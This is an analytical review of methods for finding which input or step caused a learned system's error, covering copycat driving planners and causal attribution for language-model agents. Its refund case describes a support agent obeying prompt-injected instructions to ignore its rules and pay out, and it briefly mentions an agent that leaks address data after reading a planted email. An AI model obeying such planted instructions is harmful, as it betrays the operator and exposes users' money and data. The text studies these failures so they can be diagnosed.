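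This is a worst case, and the proof covers only policies whose action is a smooth function of the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that policies did better when they chose four or eight actions at a time and carried them all out before the next observation. This reduces the feedback that makes errors grow, and may help explain why the technique is popular in robotics.

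### Causal confusion or distribution shift

Researchers disagree about what is wrong with policy A. De Haan and colleagues call the fault causal confusion, because the policy treats the light, an effect of braking, as its cause. They say the previous situation and action influence both the current input and the expert's current action. The light and the braking therefore appear together in the recordings, although the light doesn't cause the braking.

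Their remedy is to find which inputs the expert responds to. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets, and kept those that earned the most reward or agreed best with the expert. On Hopper, choosing by reward took only tens of trial runs to get close to the policy trained without the clue. In Pong, the method kept the inputs that tracked the ball and paddles and dropped the number in the corner. But it required first splitting the picture into separate factors, and choosing by agreement with the expert did not work on the Atari games.

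Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing in these experiments is confounded in the technical sense, because the policy can see every relevant variable. In Pearl's notation,

P(action | do(input)) = P(action | input)

so setting the input by hand would reveal nothing about the expert that enough recordings could not. With unlimited data covering every situation, plain cloning would recover the expert's behaviour. They blame limited data, or a network that cannot represent the expert's rule, together with feedback. The policy comes to rely on a feature that predicts well in the recordings, and its own actions then change how often each situation arises. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and in use.

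They also repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including one by de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. On the standard version of Hopper, their cloned policy scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They conclude that such benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers see in real systems.

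Spencer and colleagues seem to be right on the narrow point. Policy A could see the pedestrian, and the first frame of every stop showed that the light was the wrong thing to follow. But each stop supplied only one such frame among 50 frames of braking, and data is always limited. De Haan and colleagues' test, switching the light off to see whether the driver still brakes, checks for the faulty rule directly. The two accounts agree on what will happen on the road and differ mainly in what they recommend. Spencer and colleagues would use a simulator to find out where the policy goes, then give more weight to the recorded situations that resemble those places. That works only if the expert sometimes went there too. They also accept that more data of the same kind won't help if a real cause is missing from the input, such as a siren that the driver heard but the camera did not record.

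Guo and colleagues mention the dispute and say that the problem remains a hazard under either name. In their case, a small network corrects a robot's main policy by learning the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's. If the small network also sees the policy's action, it can cancel that action, and they prove that the task then becomes ordinary cloning of the operator. More data doesn't remove this shortcut, though with enough data the clone might be good enough that the shortcut doesn't matter. They solved the problem by withholding the policy's action from the small network.

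### Closed-loop tests of copycat planners

Newer driving systems usually include a planner, which outputs a path for the next few seconds. According to *CriticalScenes* (2026), developers still commonly score planners in open loop, by comparing the planned path with the one the human drove. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) still lists copying the expert's previous action as a shortcut that learned planners pick up, along with relying on the car's own speed and similar readings.

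Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a closed-loop test from 3,888 recorded scenes. They kept the first second of each scene and added new destinations, such as a left turn where the human had gone straight, for about 9,096 scenes in all. A planner that just extends its past motion should do badly on these. The cloned planner reached the goal in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the enlarged set. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the planner followed its most probable path regardless of the destination. When they chose the one of its six paths that ended nearest the goal, it succeeded in 31%.

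Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 50%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% of scenes and departures from the road from 9% to 27%. The new planner hardly ever got stuck, so its improvement came in large part from continuing to move.

Errors also compounded in the same simulator. The cloned planner succeeded in 38% of the original scenes when it planned once and followed that path to the end. When it replanned every tenth of a second and moved straight to the next predicted position, its success rate fell to 15%, because the first step of each plan was unreliable and each new plan started where the last one's error had left the car. A controller that smoothed the path over the next second raised the success rate to 51%.

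In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how much a planner needs live camera input by replacing it with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. This information included the road layout but not the cars, pedestrians or red lights currently there. The planner still received the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command. They ran it on several benchmarks, including NAVSIM, where a planner receives input from one recorded moment and plans four seconds of driving, which a program scores.

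| Test | With camera | With memories only |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, score | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| RealEngine, one plan per scene, score | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop, score | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, closed loop with added vehicles, score | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| Bench2Drive, closed loop, routes completed successfully | 30.5% | 9.5% |

On NAVSIM, the planner without a camera even stopped at some red lights. In most such cases that Löwens and colleagues examined, the human driver had already begun to brake when the scene started, so the planner could infer the decision to stop from the car's recorded motion. The dashboard light provided a similar clue, but here the clue misleads people reading the score, because a high score doesn't show that the planner noticed the traffic light.

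The RealEngine rows are the fairest comparison because the first two use the same scenes, though only 14 of them, and the same short time span. After the first plan in closed loop, the car's speed reflects the planner's choices instead of the human's. Bench2Drive also has longer routes that start from a standstill. A closed loop alone isn't enough to expose the problem. On another closed-loop benchmark, made mostly of straight routes, the planner scored 32.2 without a camera and 36.4 with one.

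Closed-loop tests have their own weaknesses. *RECAST* (2026) ran one planner in a simulator several times, changing only how the simulator drew the other vehicles, and the outcomes differed. A drawing error can change one decision, which changes the next view, so a fault in the simulator may be mistaken for a fault in the planner. Overall scores can also hide differences between planners. *WorkIng* (2026) compared two planners with nearly equal closed-loop scores and found that one drove more aggressively while the other broke fewer rules. Replaying a recording could not have shown this, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which strong planners got sharply worse when conditions changed, which their average scores had hidden.

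### Switching off features in a driving model

If a planner relies on the wrong thing, an engineer would like to find that dependence inside the network and remove it. Researchers have tried this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in both robot arms and cars. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studied two driving planners that take camera images and choose among candidate paths. One, GTRS, predicts separate scores for each path, including progress, collisions and obedience to traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard trained an SAE on the layer just before this scoring, with 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

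To interpret a feature, they looked at the scenes that activated it most and traced its influence back to the camera image. Several features responded to a car ahead, varying with its distance, type and colour. They then replaced each feature's value with its average and measured how the predicted scores changed.

The features for a car ahead affected every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the planner has learned to treat a car close in front as a sign of a junction, since the two often appear together. If so, the planner might misjudge a red light on an empty road. Their analysis doesn't test this, but it gives a far more specific warning than a heat map that highlights the car ahead.

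They also switched off three features. One lowered several of the predicted scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The results on NAVSIM were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
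| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the SAE had lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the gain over the original planner is smaller, about 0.07. The gain still shows that the three features affect the planner's choices. But Motzkus and Bernhard chose them for their influence on the scores and don't say what they represent, so the correction didn't require understanding the fault. Switching off three other features of similar strength would show whether the gain is specific to these three.

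Motzkus and Bernhard tested the correction only on NAVSIM's scenes, not in a closed loop. They describe improved "closed-loop behavior", but in their introduction they call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark. The version of NAVSIM that uses this overall score adds a second stage, with artificial views from slightly different positions. But as Löwens and colleagues explain, these are still positions a law-abiding car would reach, so the planner's errors have little chance to build up.

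The drop in progress makes this gap more serious. Löwens and colleagues found that their planner without a camera avoided trouble on NAVSIM partly by driving slowly, since a slow car meets fewer others in four seconds. The edited planner also drives more cautiously and may gain points the same way. Over a whole journey, it might be safer, or it might hesitate at junctions and get stuck. *RECAST* has already run a version of GTRS in closed loop, so it looks feasible to test the original and edited planners on the same simulated routes, including some with a red light and no car ahead.

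## A support agent's wrongful refund: finding the step responsible

An agent built on a language model leaves a readable record of its run, so its faults might seem easier to find than a driving planner's. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives an example where the obvious reading of the record is wrong. A customer-support agent receives a message with planted instructions to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The agent then takes four steps:

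1. It looks up the order.
2. It decides to give a refund.
3. It issues the refund.
4. It writes a polite confirmation.

By the time the agent issues the refund at step 3, its history includes its own statement that it will give one, and language models tend to carry on from what they have already written. In a made-up example, the agent might choose a refund 30% of the time at step 2 but 99% of the time at step 3. A developer who blamed step 3 because the money leaves there might restrict the refund tool. That would limit the loss, but the agent would be just as ready to obey planted instructions about something else.

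A per-step explanation of step 3 has the same weakness. It would correctly point to the decision written just before, but might never reach the customer's message. If the agent calls the refund tool without first writing down a decision, the record has a single step for both the decision and the call, so the distinction between them disappears.

The answer also depends on what "responsible" means. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest step where correcting a mistake, and adjusting the later actions to fit, would turn failure into success. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose a second agent has to check every refund and approves this one. The decision at step 2 is responsible under the first definition, but the approval is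 responsible under the second, because the checker could still have stopped the refund.

### Asking a model to read the log

The easiest approach is to give the record to a language model and ask which step went wrong. Zhang and colleagues built a test of this, Who&When, using 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

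The main judge was GPT-4o. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was best at naming the step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but even then it was right only 14.2% of the time. That figure averages over short and long logs. On logs of at most ten steps, it scored 25.5% when given the correct answer to the task and 15.3% without it, compared with 19.1% for random guessing. On longer logs, it scored 7.0% with the answer and 8.8% without it, compared with 4.2% for guessing.

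Shah still cites 14% as the state of the art, but newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these results on Who&When:

| Judge | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from the 2025 study | 15.3–25.5% | 7.0–8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
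| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The new percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log changes a model's score by 3.6 points, and the ranking of the top models means little. Zheng and colleagues describe the top models as only modestly better than small open ones on long logs. That seems too harsh, since the best small model in the same comparison scored 10.7%.

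They also trained linear probes on the small models' activations. Qwen 7B identified the right step in at most 14.3% of short logs, but a probe found it in 47.6%. They conclude that the models' activations contain information about the error that is missing from their answers. But the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was given none, so part of the gap may come from the probe learning what this benchmark's errors usually look like.

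Judges also do better when they can see what each agent received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* recorded each agent's inputs and outputs for 220 failures. A judge that could search these full records found the right step in 30.3% of cases, compared with about 17% when it saw only the outputs. In the refund case, an outputs-only log would leave out the customer's message, which contains the planted instructions.

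Finding the responsible step is still very hard in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. With the same model, five existing methods scored 30% to 36% on Who&When but 3% to 13% on this benchmark, though the tasks differed as well as the run lengths. A new method reached 24.1%. People find it hard too. Two annotators labelling the same run independently chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later settled the disagreements, but because the labels are so contestable, it is hard to know what score a perfect judge would get.

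Planting an error in a run avoids the need for human labels, but it can leave traces besides the error itself. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of a text-game agent with planted errors. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step in isolation found the error every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs. Planting the error had also removed the agent's written reasoning from the later steps, and judges trained on these labels had largely learned to look for where the reasoning stopped. They scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning, while untrained judges lost at most 9.

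Even a judge that spots a real mistake may not have found the cause. *VERSE* (2026) planted 3,868 single faults in runs that had succeeded, then replayed the runs. Only 35.7% of the faults made the run fail. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused failure 44% to 50% of the time, while faults in the context did so only 6.7% of the time.

Chaduvula and colleagues gave GPT-5 the easier task of checking whether an agent had broken any of six general rules during a run. They used 50 airline customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench benchmark and did not tell GPT-5 which runs had succeeded. GPT-5 flagged the agent for losing track of the state of the task in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs flagged for this error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others.

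In their abstract, they write that the error "reduces success probability by 49%", which is the 36-point gap in relative terms. "Reduces" is too strong, since a difficult task could cause both the error and the failure. The percentages also imply that only 16 runs contained the error. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, just 2 of 33 runs succeeded, so comparing successes with failures provides very little evidence.

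Besides making the uneven comparison with feature attribution described earlier, the study did not check the judge's diagnoses against known faults. It is better evidence about which errors tend to accompany failure than about who or what can find the responsible step.

### Scoring what made the refund more likely

A judge reading the log is usually a different model from the agent, and can only give an opinion about it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, instead use the agent's own model to measure how each piece of history changes the probability of the final action. They divide the history into pieces C_1, C_2 and so on, each of them one observation or one action, and compute

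ψ_i = log p(a_T | C_1, …, C_i)

g_i = ψ_i − ψ_(i−1)

Here a_T is the action to explain, and g_i is the temporal gain of piece i. A large gain means the action became much more likely once that piece was in the history. The method works even when the run hasn't failed. In an illustration by Qian and colleagues, a customer asks only about a late parcel and the agent immediately gives a refund. The customer may be pleased, so no error appears in the log, but the method traces the refund to a stored memory of high ratings for past refunds.

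For Shah's agent, the calculation might go like this, again with made-up probabilities:

| Piece added to the history | Probability of the refund call | Temporal gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's standing instructions | 0.001 | – |
| The customer's message | 0.25 | 5.52 |
| The order record | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| The written decision to refund | 0.99 | 1.19 |

The message has by far the largest gain on the logarithmic scale. The decision would rank first in plain probability, since it adds 0.69 and the message adds only 0.25. The logarithmic scale gives more weight to a step that makes an almost impossible action possible, which is probably what an investigator looking for planted instructions wants.

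A more serious problem is that the method scores the exact text of the action. A real refund call would contain an order number, which the model could hardly predict before the lookup. The order record might then get a very large gain even though it had no bearing on whether to give a refund. Qian and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead of exact text, but leave this to future work.

Having picked out an important piece, they score each sentence s within it. One score measures how far the log-probability of the action falls when they remove the sentence. The other compares the sentence alone with the whole history up to that piece. When they add the two, the term for the whole history cancels, leaving

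score(s) = log p(a_T | s) − log p(a_T | that history without s)

A sentence therefore scores highly if it alone predicts the action better than everything else does. In one test, an agent read an email containing planted instructions and sent private address data to a stranger. The email got the highest gain of any piece, and the planted instruction got the highest score of any sentence in it.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on only eight runs, which they constructed for the test. In 94% of cases, human annotators had also chosen the method's top sentence. But the annotators, too, were judging what had probably influenced the model, and the test covered only sentences within pieces that the method had already selected.

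Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, published a much larger test in August. It has 1,351 runs drawn from three existing collections, two of them designed to test agent security and one to test both security and usefulness. Each run has a label for the action to explain and for the one earlier piece that mainly caused it. Language models helped to write and check the labels, with some human review. The test compares temporal gain with leave-one-out, which removes one piece from the full history and measures how far the probability of the action falls. The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first:

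| Action to explain | Runs labelled | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 532 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusing for safety | 410 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,351 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Leave-one-out did better overall, but it might fail in cases like the refund. Deleting the customer's message while keeping the written decision leaves the refund call almost certain, so leave-one-out gives nearly all the credit to the decision and almost none to the message.

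For unsafe actions, leave-one-out ranked the cause first in 85% of runs when the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when it came earlier. In the unsafe runs that also have labels for intermediate steps, leave-one-out placed 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the harm among its top three, depending on the collection, but only 21% to 29% of the steps through which the attack took hold. Temporal gain found more of those steps than leave-one-out did in two collections, but none in the third.

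These scores measure agreement with labels, and the benchmark's creators acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. Both methods also leave the rest of the record unchanged, so neither can show what the agent would have decided if the customer's message had been harmless.

### Running the agent again

Shah's software changes one step and lets the agent continue from there. Because the agent chooses partly at random, the software does this many times and counts how often the outcome is bad. It offers the same five operations that *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* lists. In the refund case they could be:

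- drawing an action again, by letting the agent reconsider at step 2
- forcing an action, by making it decline the refund
- replacing an observation, by having the lookup return an order too old for a refund
- editing the context, by deleting the planted instructions
- changing the policy, by giving the run to a different model from step 2 onwards.

To assign responsibility, the software uses only the first. It keeps everything before a step as recorded, draws that step again, and lets all later steps follow. This measures the step's total effect, so redrawing the harmless lookup at step 1 also appears to help, because it gives the agent another chance at step 2. Shah therefore uses the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, rather than the step with the largest effect. That step is the last point at which deciding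 again still seems to rescue the run.

With the earlier figures, about 30% of runs would end in a refund after redrawing step 1 or step 2, 99% after redrawing step 3, and all of them after redrawing step 4. Fifty repetitions would usually be too few to detect the small effect at step 3, so the rule would correctly choose step 2. With 2,000 repetitions, about 20 runs would end without a refund after redrawing step 3. The interval would then exclude zero, and the rule would wrongly choose step 3, which only carried out the decision. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this.

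Redrawing can also miss the cause entirely. If the planted instructions worked every time, the agent would decide on a refund in every redraw, and no step would show any effect. Deleting the instructions would reveal the cause. Editing the context is therefore worth trying whenever redrawing finds nothing, because redrawing is least informative for the agents most vulnerable to an attack.

In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank replay as stronger evidence than signs of progress or traces of where information went. They also warn that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services limit what one can replay. Replaying a real refund 50 times could send out 50 refunds, so Shah's demonstrations use mock tools. A run replayed without changes may still differ from the original, because commercially hosted models can vary even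 at their most predictable settings. The software therefore reports how often replayed actions match the originals.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* provides some evidence from systems doing realistic tasks. A judge proposed suspect steps from the full log, then re-ran the system to check them. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a much smaller gain than the full logs had brought. But the reruns tested only those suspects, so they could not have found a step the judge had missed.

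### When two steps have to go wrong together

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a refund goes out only if one agent wrongly proposes it and another wrongly approves it. Each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, independently of the other, and in the recorded run both went wrong. Let v be the probability of a bad outcome when some steps stay as recorded and the others are drawn again:

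| Steps kept as recorded | v |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Either one alone | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

The two mistakes together raised the probability from 0.09 to 1, so the total effect to divide between them is 0.91. Redrawing either step while keeping the other lowers the probability from 1 to 0.3, so each has an effect of 0.7. These add up to 1.4, which is more than the total. In Shah's method, later steps also respond, so redrawing the proposal redraws the approval too. The effects are then 0.91 for the proposal and 0.7 for the approval, which add up to 1.61. The point-of-commitment rule would assign all the responsibility to the approval, although the two mistakes contributed equally.

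The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the total exactly. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, give the general formula. For a run of T steps, the share of step t is

φ_t = the sum, over every set Z of other steps, of [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [v(Z and t) − v(Z)]

where |Z| is the number of steps in Z. This is the average difference that step t makes as one adds the steps in every possible order. With two steps there are two orders:

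1. If the step comes first, it raises v from 0.09 to 0.3, a difference of 0.21.
2. If it comes second, it raises v from 0.3 to 1, a difference of 0.7.
3. The average is (0.21 + 0.7)/2 = 0.455.

Each of the two steps gets a share of 0.455, for a total of 0.91. In a simulation of this kind, Shah's software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and a share near zero for a third step that had no influence.

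Faults seem to combine in practice. In the *VERSE* experiment, 81% of runs with two planted faults failed. If each fault had acted independently at the average rate for single faults, about 59% would have failed. The pairs may have contained more damaging kinds of fault, though, so this is only suggestive.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, because the number of sets of steps doubles with each added step. Four steps have 16 sets and twenty have more than a million, so Shah's software samples orders of the steps at random.

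A deeper problem is that keeping one step and redrawing another can produce a run that makes no sense. In the original refund case, the calculation requires keeping the refund call at step 3 while redrawing the decision at step 2, so the agent might decide against a refund and then issue it anyway. If the agent otherwise always follows its decision, v is 0.3 when neither step is kept and 1 in every other case. The Shapley value is then 0.35 for each step, which puts half the blame on the step that only executed the decision. This is the mistake Shah set out to avoid. The method works better for steps that can go wrong separately.

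Li and colleagues make replay less random by reusing what happened in the recorded run wherever the situation is unchanged. This helps to separate skill from luck. For example, if a coin toss settles the reward whatever the agent does last, the agent's last action gets no credit for winning. They tested the idea in small simulated environments where the same situation can easily recur. There would be little to reuse with a language-model agent, because changing one word creates a new history.

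Shah likewise checked the point-of-commitment rule and the Shapley estimates only on small synthetic models with a known cause, and demonstrated the software on a support agent with mock tools. These checks show that the calculations work when the causes are simple and every step can be replayed. Shah reports no test on natural failures. Who&When would be awkward to use for such a test because its logs omit the agents' inputs, but the 220 failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* come with full records and systems that researchers can rerun.

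## A four-step test with known causes: when attribution methods disagree

When a real agent fails, nobody knows for certain which step was responsible, so there is little to check an attribution method against. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Ajay Mahale gets around this with an artificial run whose causes are known in advance. It has four steps, and each step chooses 0 or 1:

- a_0, an idle step, chooses at random and affects nothing.
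- a_1, a retrieval, also chooses at random.
- a_2, another idle step, chooses at random and affects nothing.
- a_3, a tool call, copies a_1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is

y = 0.5 a_1 + 0.5 a_3

The retrieval therefore influences the outcome both directly and through the tool call. A lending agent might work like this if the credit record it retrieves counts towards the decision and also determines what it does next.

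The simulation draws a random number u_3 between 0 and 1, and the tool call copies if u_3 is below 0.9. In the run to be explained, the choices were (0, 1, 1, 1) and u_3 was 0.770, so y = 1.

### Three scores for each step

All three scores begin the same way. One redraws a single step's choice from the unchanged policy, works out the average outcome, and subtracts the original outcome. The scores differ in what happens to the later steps:

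1. For the total effect with fresh randomness, later steps choose again using new random numbers. Shah's replay software measures this.
2. For the total effect with the original randomness, later steps choose again but reuse their random numbers from the original run. This technique is called common random numbers.
3. For the direct effect, later steps repeat their original actions whatever the redrawn step chose.

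For the retrieval, the calculations are:

1. With fresh randomness, a_1 and a_3 each equal 1 half the time. The average outcome is 0.5, and the score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.
2. With the original randomness, u_3 is still 0.770, so the tool call copies whatever the retrieval chose. The outcome is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the score is again −0.5.
3. With a_3 pinned at 1, the outcome is 1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average is 0.75, and the score is −0.25.

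Subtracting the direct effect from the second total effect leaves the indirect effect, −0.25, which is the part that passed through the tool call. The full results are:

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_0, idle | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a_1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| a_2, idle | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
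| a_3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

As with the harmless lookup in the refund case, redrawing the idle first step, a_0, also redraws the later steps, so a_0 gets the same score as the retrieval in the first column. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so more repetitions would not help. With the original randomness, the retrieval is still 1 after a_0 changes, so a_0 correctly scores zero.

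### When the decisive step scores zero

The second score fails on about one run in ten. Suppose u_3 is 0.95, so the tool call chooses 0 when the retrieval chooses 1, and vice versa. The retrieval's direct effect is 0.25 in size, but its effect through the tool call cancels it. The outcome is therefore 0.5 whichever option the retrieval chooses, and redrawing the retrieval gives a score of exactly zero.

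The zero is correct in one sense, because with that random number the retrieval's choice made no difference to the result. But an idle step would also score zero, so someone with only one run could not tell the two apart from this score. The two routes cancel exactly only if they have equal weight. If the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, the retrieval's score on these runs would have a magnitude of 0.1 instead of its usual 0.5, and a noisy measurement could easily miss an effect that small.

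The failure also depends on how we model the randomness. Mahale's random number determines whether the tool call copies the retrieval or does the opposite. If the tool call instead returned 1 whenever u_3 was below its current probability of returning 1, which is 0.9 after a retrieval of 1 and 0.1 after a retrieval of 0, recorded runs would look the same. But with u_3 = 0.95, the tool call would now return 0 whatever the retrieval was. If the retrieval was originally 1, redrawing it would score −0.25, and the cancellation would disappear. Li and colleagues reuse recorded choices only in unchanged situations, which would give −0.225. No amount of recorded behaviour can show which of these is right, so such a score partly reflects an assumption about the agent.

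Routes can work against each other without any such assumption. Mahale gives the example of a retrieval that supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. Reporting the share of the effect that passed through later steps then makes little sense. If the outcome were y = 0.2 a_1 − 0.8 a_3, the retrieval in the original run would have a total effect of +0.30, a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of +0.40, so the share would be 133%. Statisticians have known about this problem for 30 years. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share before noticing it.

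### Steps that never change, and actions that would rarely follow

Redrawing can't test a step where the agent always makes the same choice, as when planted instructions work every time. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, all three of its scores would be zero, even though forcing it to choose 0 would halve the outcome. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often a redraw changed the action. In a simulation of this case, redraws changed the tool call 0% of the time and the retrieval 50.5% of the time, so the tool call's zero scores mean only that redrawing never tested its effect.

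The remedy is to force a different action. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this with software agents at steps where replays keep producing the same action. They execute the substitute and let the agent continue from the actual result. But the effect then depends on which substitute they pick, and they have to assume that a slightly altered version of the agent might have chosen it.

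The direct effect has a similar weakness. Calculating it for the retrieval means pinning the tool call at 1 even when the retrieval has changed to 0. The agent would make that call only one time in ten, or one time in a hundred if the tool call copied the retrieval 99% of the time. Averaging over all redraws hides this, because the pinned action is very likely when the retrieval is redrawn as 1, and the average probability is 50% however faithfully the tool call copies. Mahale therefore reports the two cases separately and treats the indirect effect as a rough bound when the pinned action is unlikely.

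### Where the outcome became inevitable, and whose choice made the difference

Mahale then compared two ways of identifying the responsible step on 60 random runs of the chain. Shah's point-of-commitment rule picks the latest step where redrawing still changes the outcome, which was the tool call in every run. The other method picks the step with the largest total effect under the original randomness, which was the retrieval in 52 runs.

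The tool call and the retrieval are both defensible answers. The outcome became inevitable at the tool call, because until then the agent could still have done the opposite of what it chose at the retrieval. But the choice that made the difference was the one at the retrieval, and the tool call only carried it out. A developer who wants a last check before anything irreversible happens would put it at the tool call, while one who wants the agent to choose better would work on the retrieval. Anyone who reports a cause should therefore say which of these two kinds they mean.

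The other eight runs are presumably those where the tool call went against the retrieval. The retrieval then scores zero and the tool call scores 0.45 in absolute value, so both methods attribute the result to the tool call. That seems right, since going against the retrieval changed the result.

The two methods disagree on 52 of the 60 runs because the commitment rule counts even small effects. When the tool call copies the retrieval, redrawing the tool call changes the average outcome by only 0.05. With a minimum effect size of 0.1, as in the refund case, the commitment rule would name the retrieval on all those runs, and the two methods would agree on every run of the chain.

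### Trying it on real agents

Mahale also planned a test on a live system to compare the steps that ordinary monitoring tools highlight, such as the slowest or the wordiest, with the steps that affected the decision. Mahale published the plan but did not run the test because no suitable regulated system was available. The results above therefore show how the scores behave when the causes are simple and known, but not how often each problem arises in practice.

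He and colleagues did try to measure the effects of steps in real agents. Their main score needs no record of the original random numbers. Let v_t be the average outcome when the agent carries on afresh from the end of step t. The score of step t is v_t − v_(t−1), or how much that step raised the expected outcome. On Mahale's chain, the averages would be:

| Run | Before the run | After a_0 | After a_1 | After a_2 | After a_3 |
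|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Same choices, but the tool call does the opposite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In the original run, the four steps score 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05. In the other run, they score 0, 0.45, 0 and −0.45. The idle steps score zero both times, and the retrieval keeps its score even on the kind of run where it scores zero with common random numbers. This score looks like the better default for anyone able to run the replays.

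The replays take a long time, though. He and colleagues gave an agent bug reports and asked it to find the files that needed changing. They estimated effects at 190 points in 38 runs, using 1,901 replays that took 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% of the effects were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They found that the variation between replays depended mostly on the task and hardly at all on the step, and they doubt that more replays would solve the problem.

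That may be too pessimistic. Each estimate used only eight replays, and in half of the segments measured, the replays did not vary. If a step raised the chance of success from 50% to 80%, eight replays before it and eight after would usually miss the difference. The study shows that the effects of single steps are hard to measure with so few replays, not that the steps don't matter, as He and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations.

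They also tested language models as judges of the same kind of run. With the judge and its instructions unchanged, they either showed it the whole run or hid everything after the step it was scoring. Seeing the later steps moved the blame later in 59 of 70 runs, by just over half the length of the run on average, and two other judges showed a similar shift. This shows that the two kinds of judging can't be measuring the same thing. He and colleagues regard the shift as a bias towards late steps, but no one knows the true cause in these runs, so the judge that saw less may have blamed steps too early. Later steps can also contain evidence that an investigator needs. In Mahale's chain, for example, only the tool call itself shows that it did the opposite.

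### What a log has to contain

To calculate any of these scores, an investigator has to restart the agent from the middle of an old run. That takes random seeds and a snapshot of the environment, which, as Liu and Li point out, a text history can't supply. Mahale lists twelve requirements for a log, of which these matter most for replay:

- the order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used
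- the full input and output of every step
- a fixed rule for scoring the outcome that doesn't rely on a language model
- the source of each random number, tied to the run and step
- the model's probabilities when it made each choice
- the exact versions of the model, software and hardware
- which tools are safe to run again
- any outside data the agent read, and when it read it.

According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already record enough to reconstruct the order of events, but not enough to replay them. Recording the random numbers takes almost no extra effort if developers plan for it, but they can't be recovered afterwards. Mahale calls this the most important practice to adopt early, because without the random numbers the second score becomes the same as the first and idle steps look decisive. The averages in the table above distinguish idle steps from decisive ones with fresh randomness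 alone, which suggests that Mahale overstates the problem. A log without the random numbers would still be useful if it recorded everything else.

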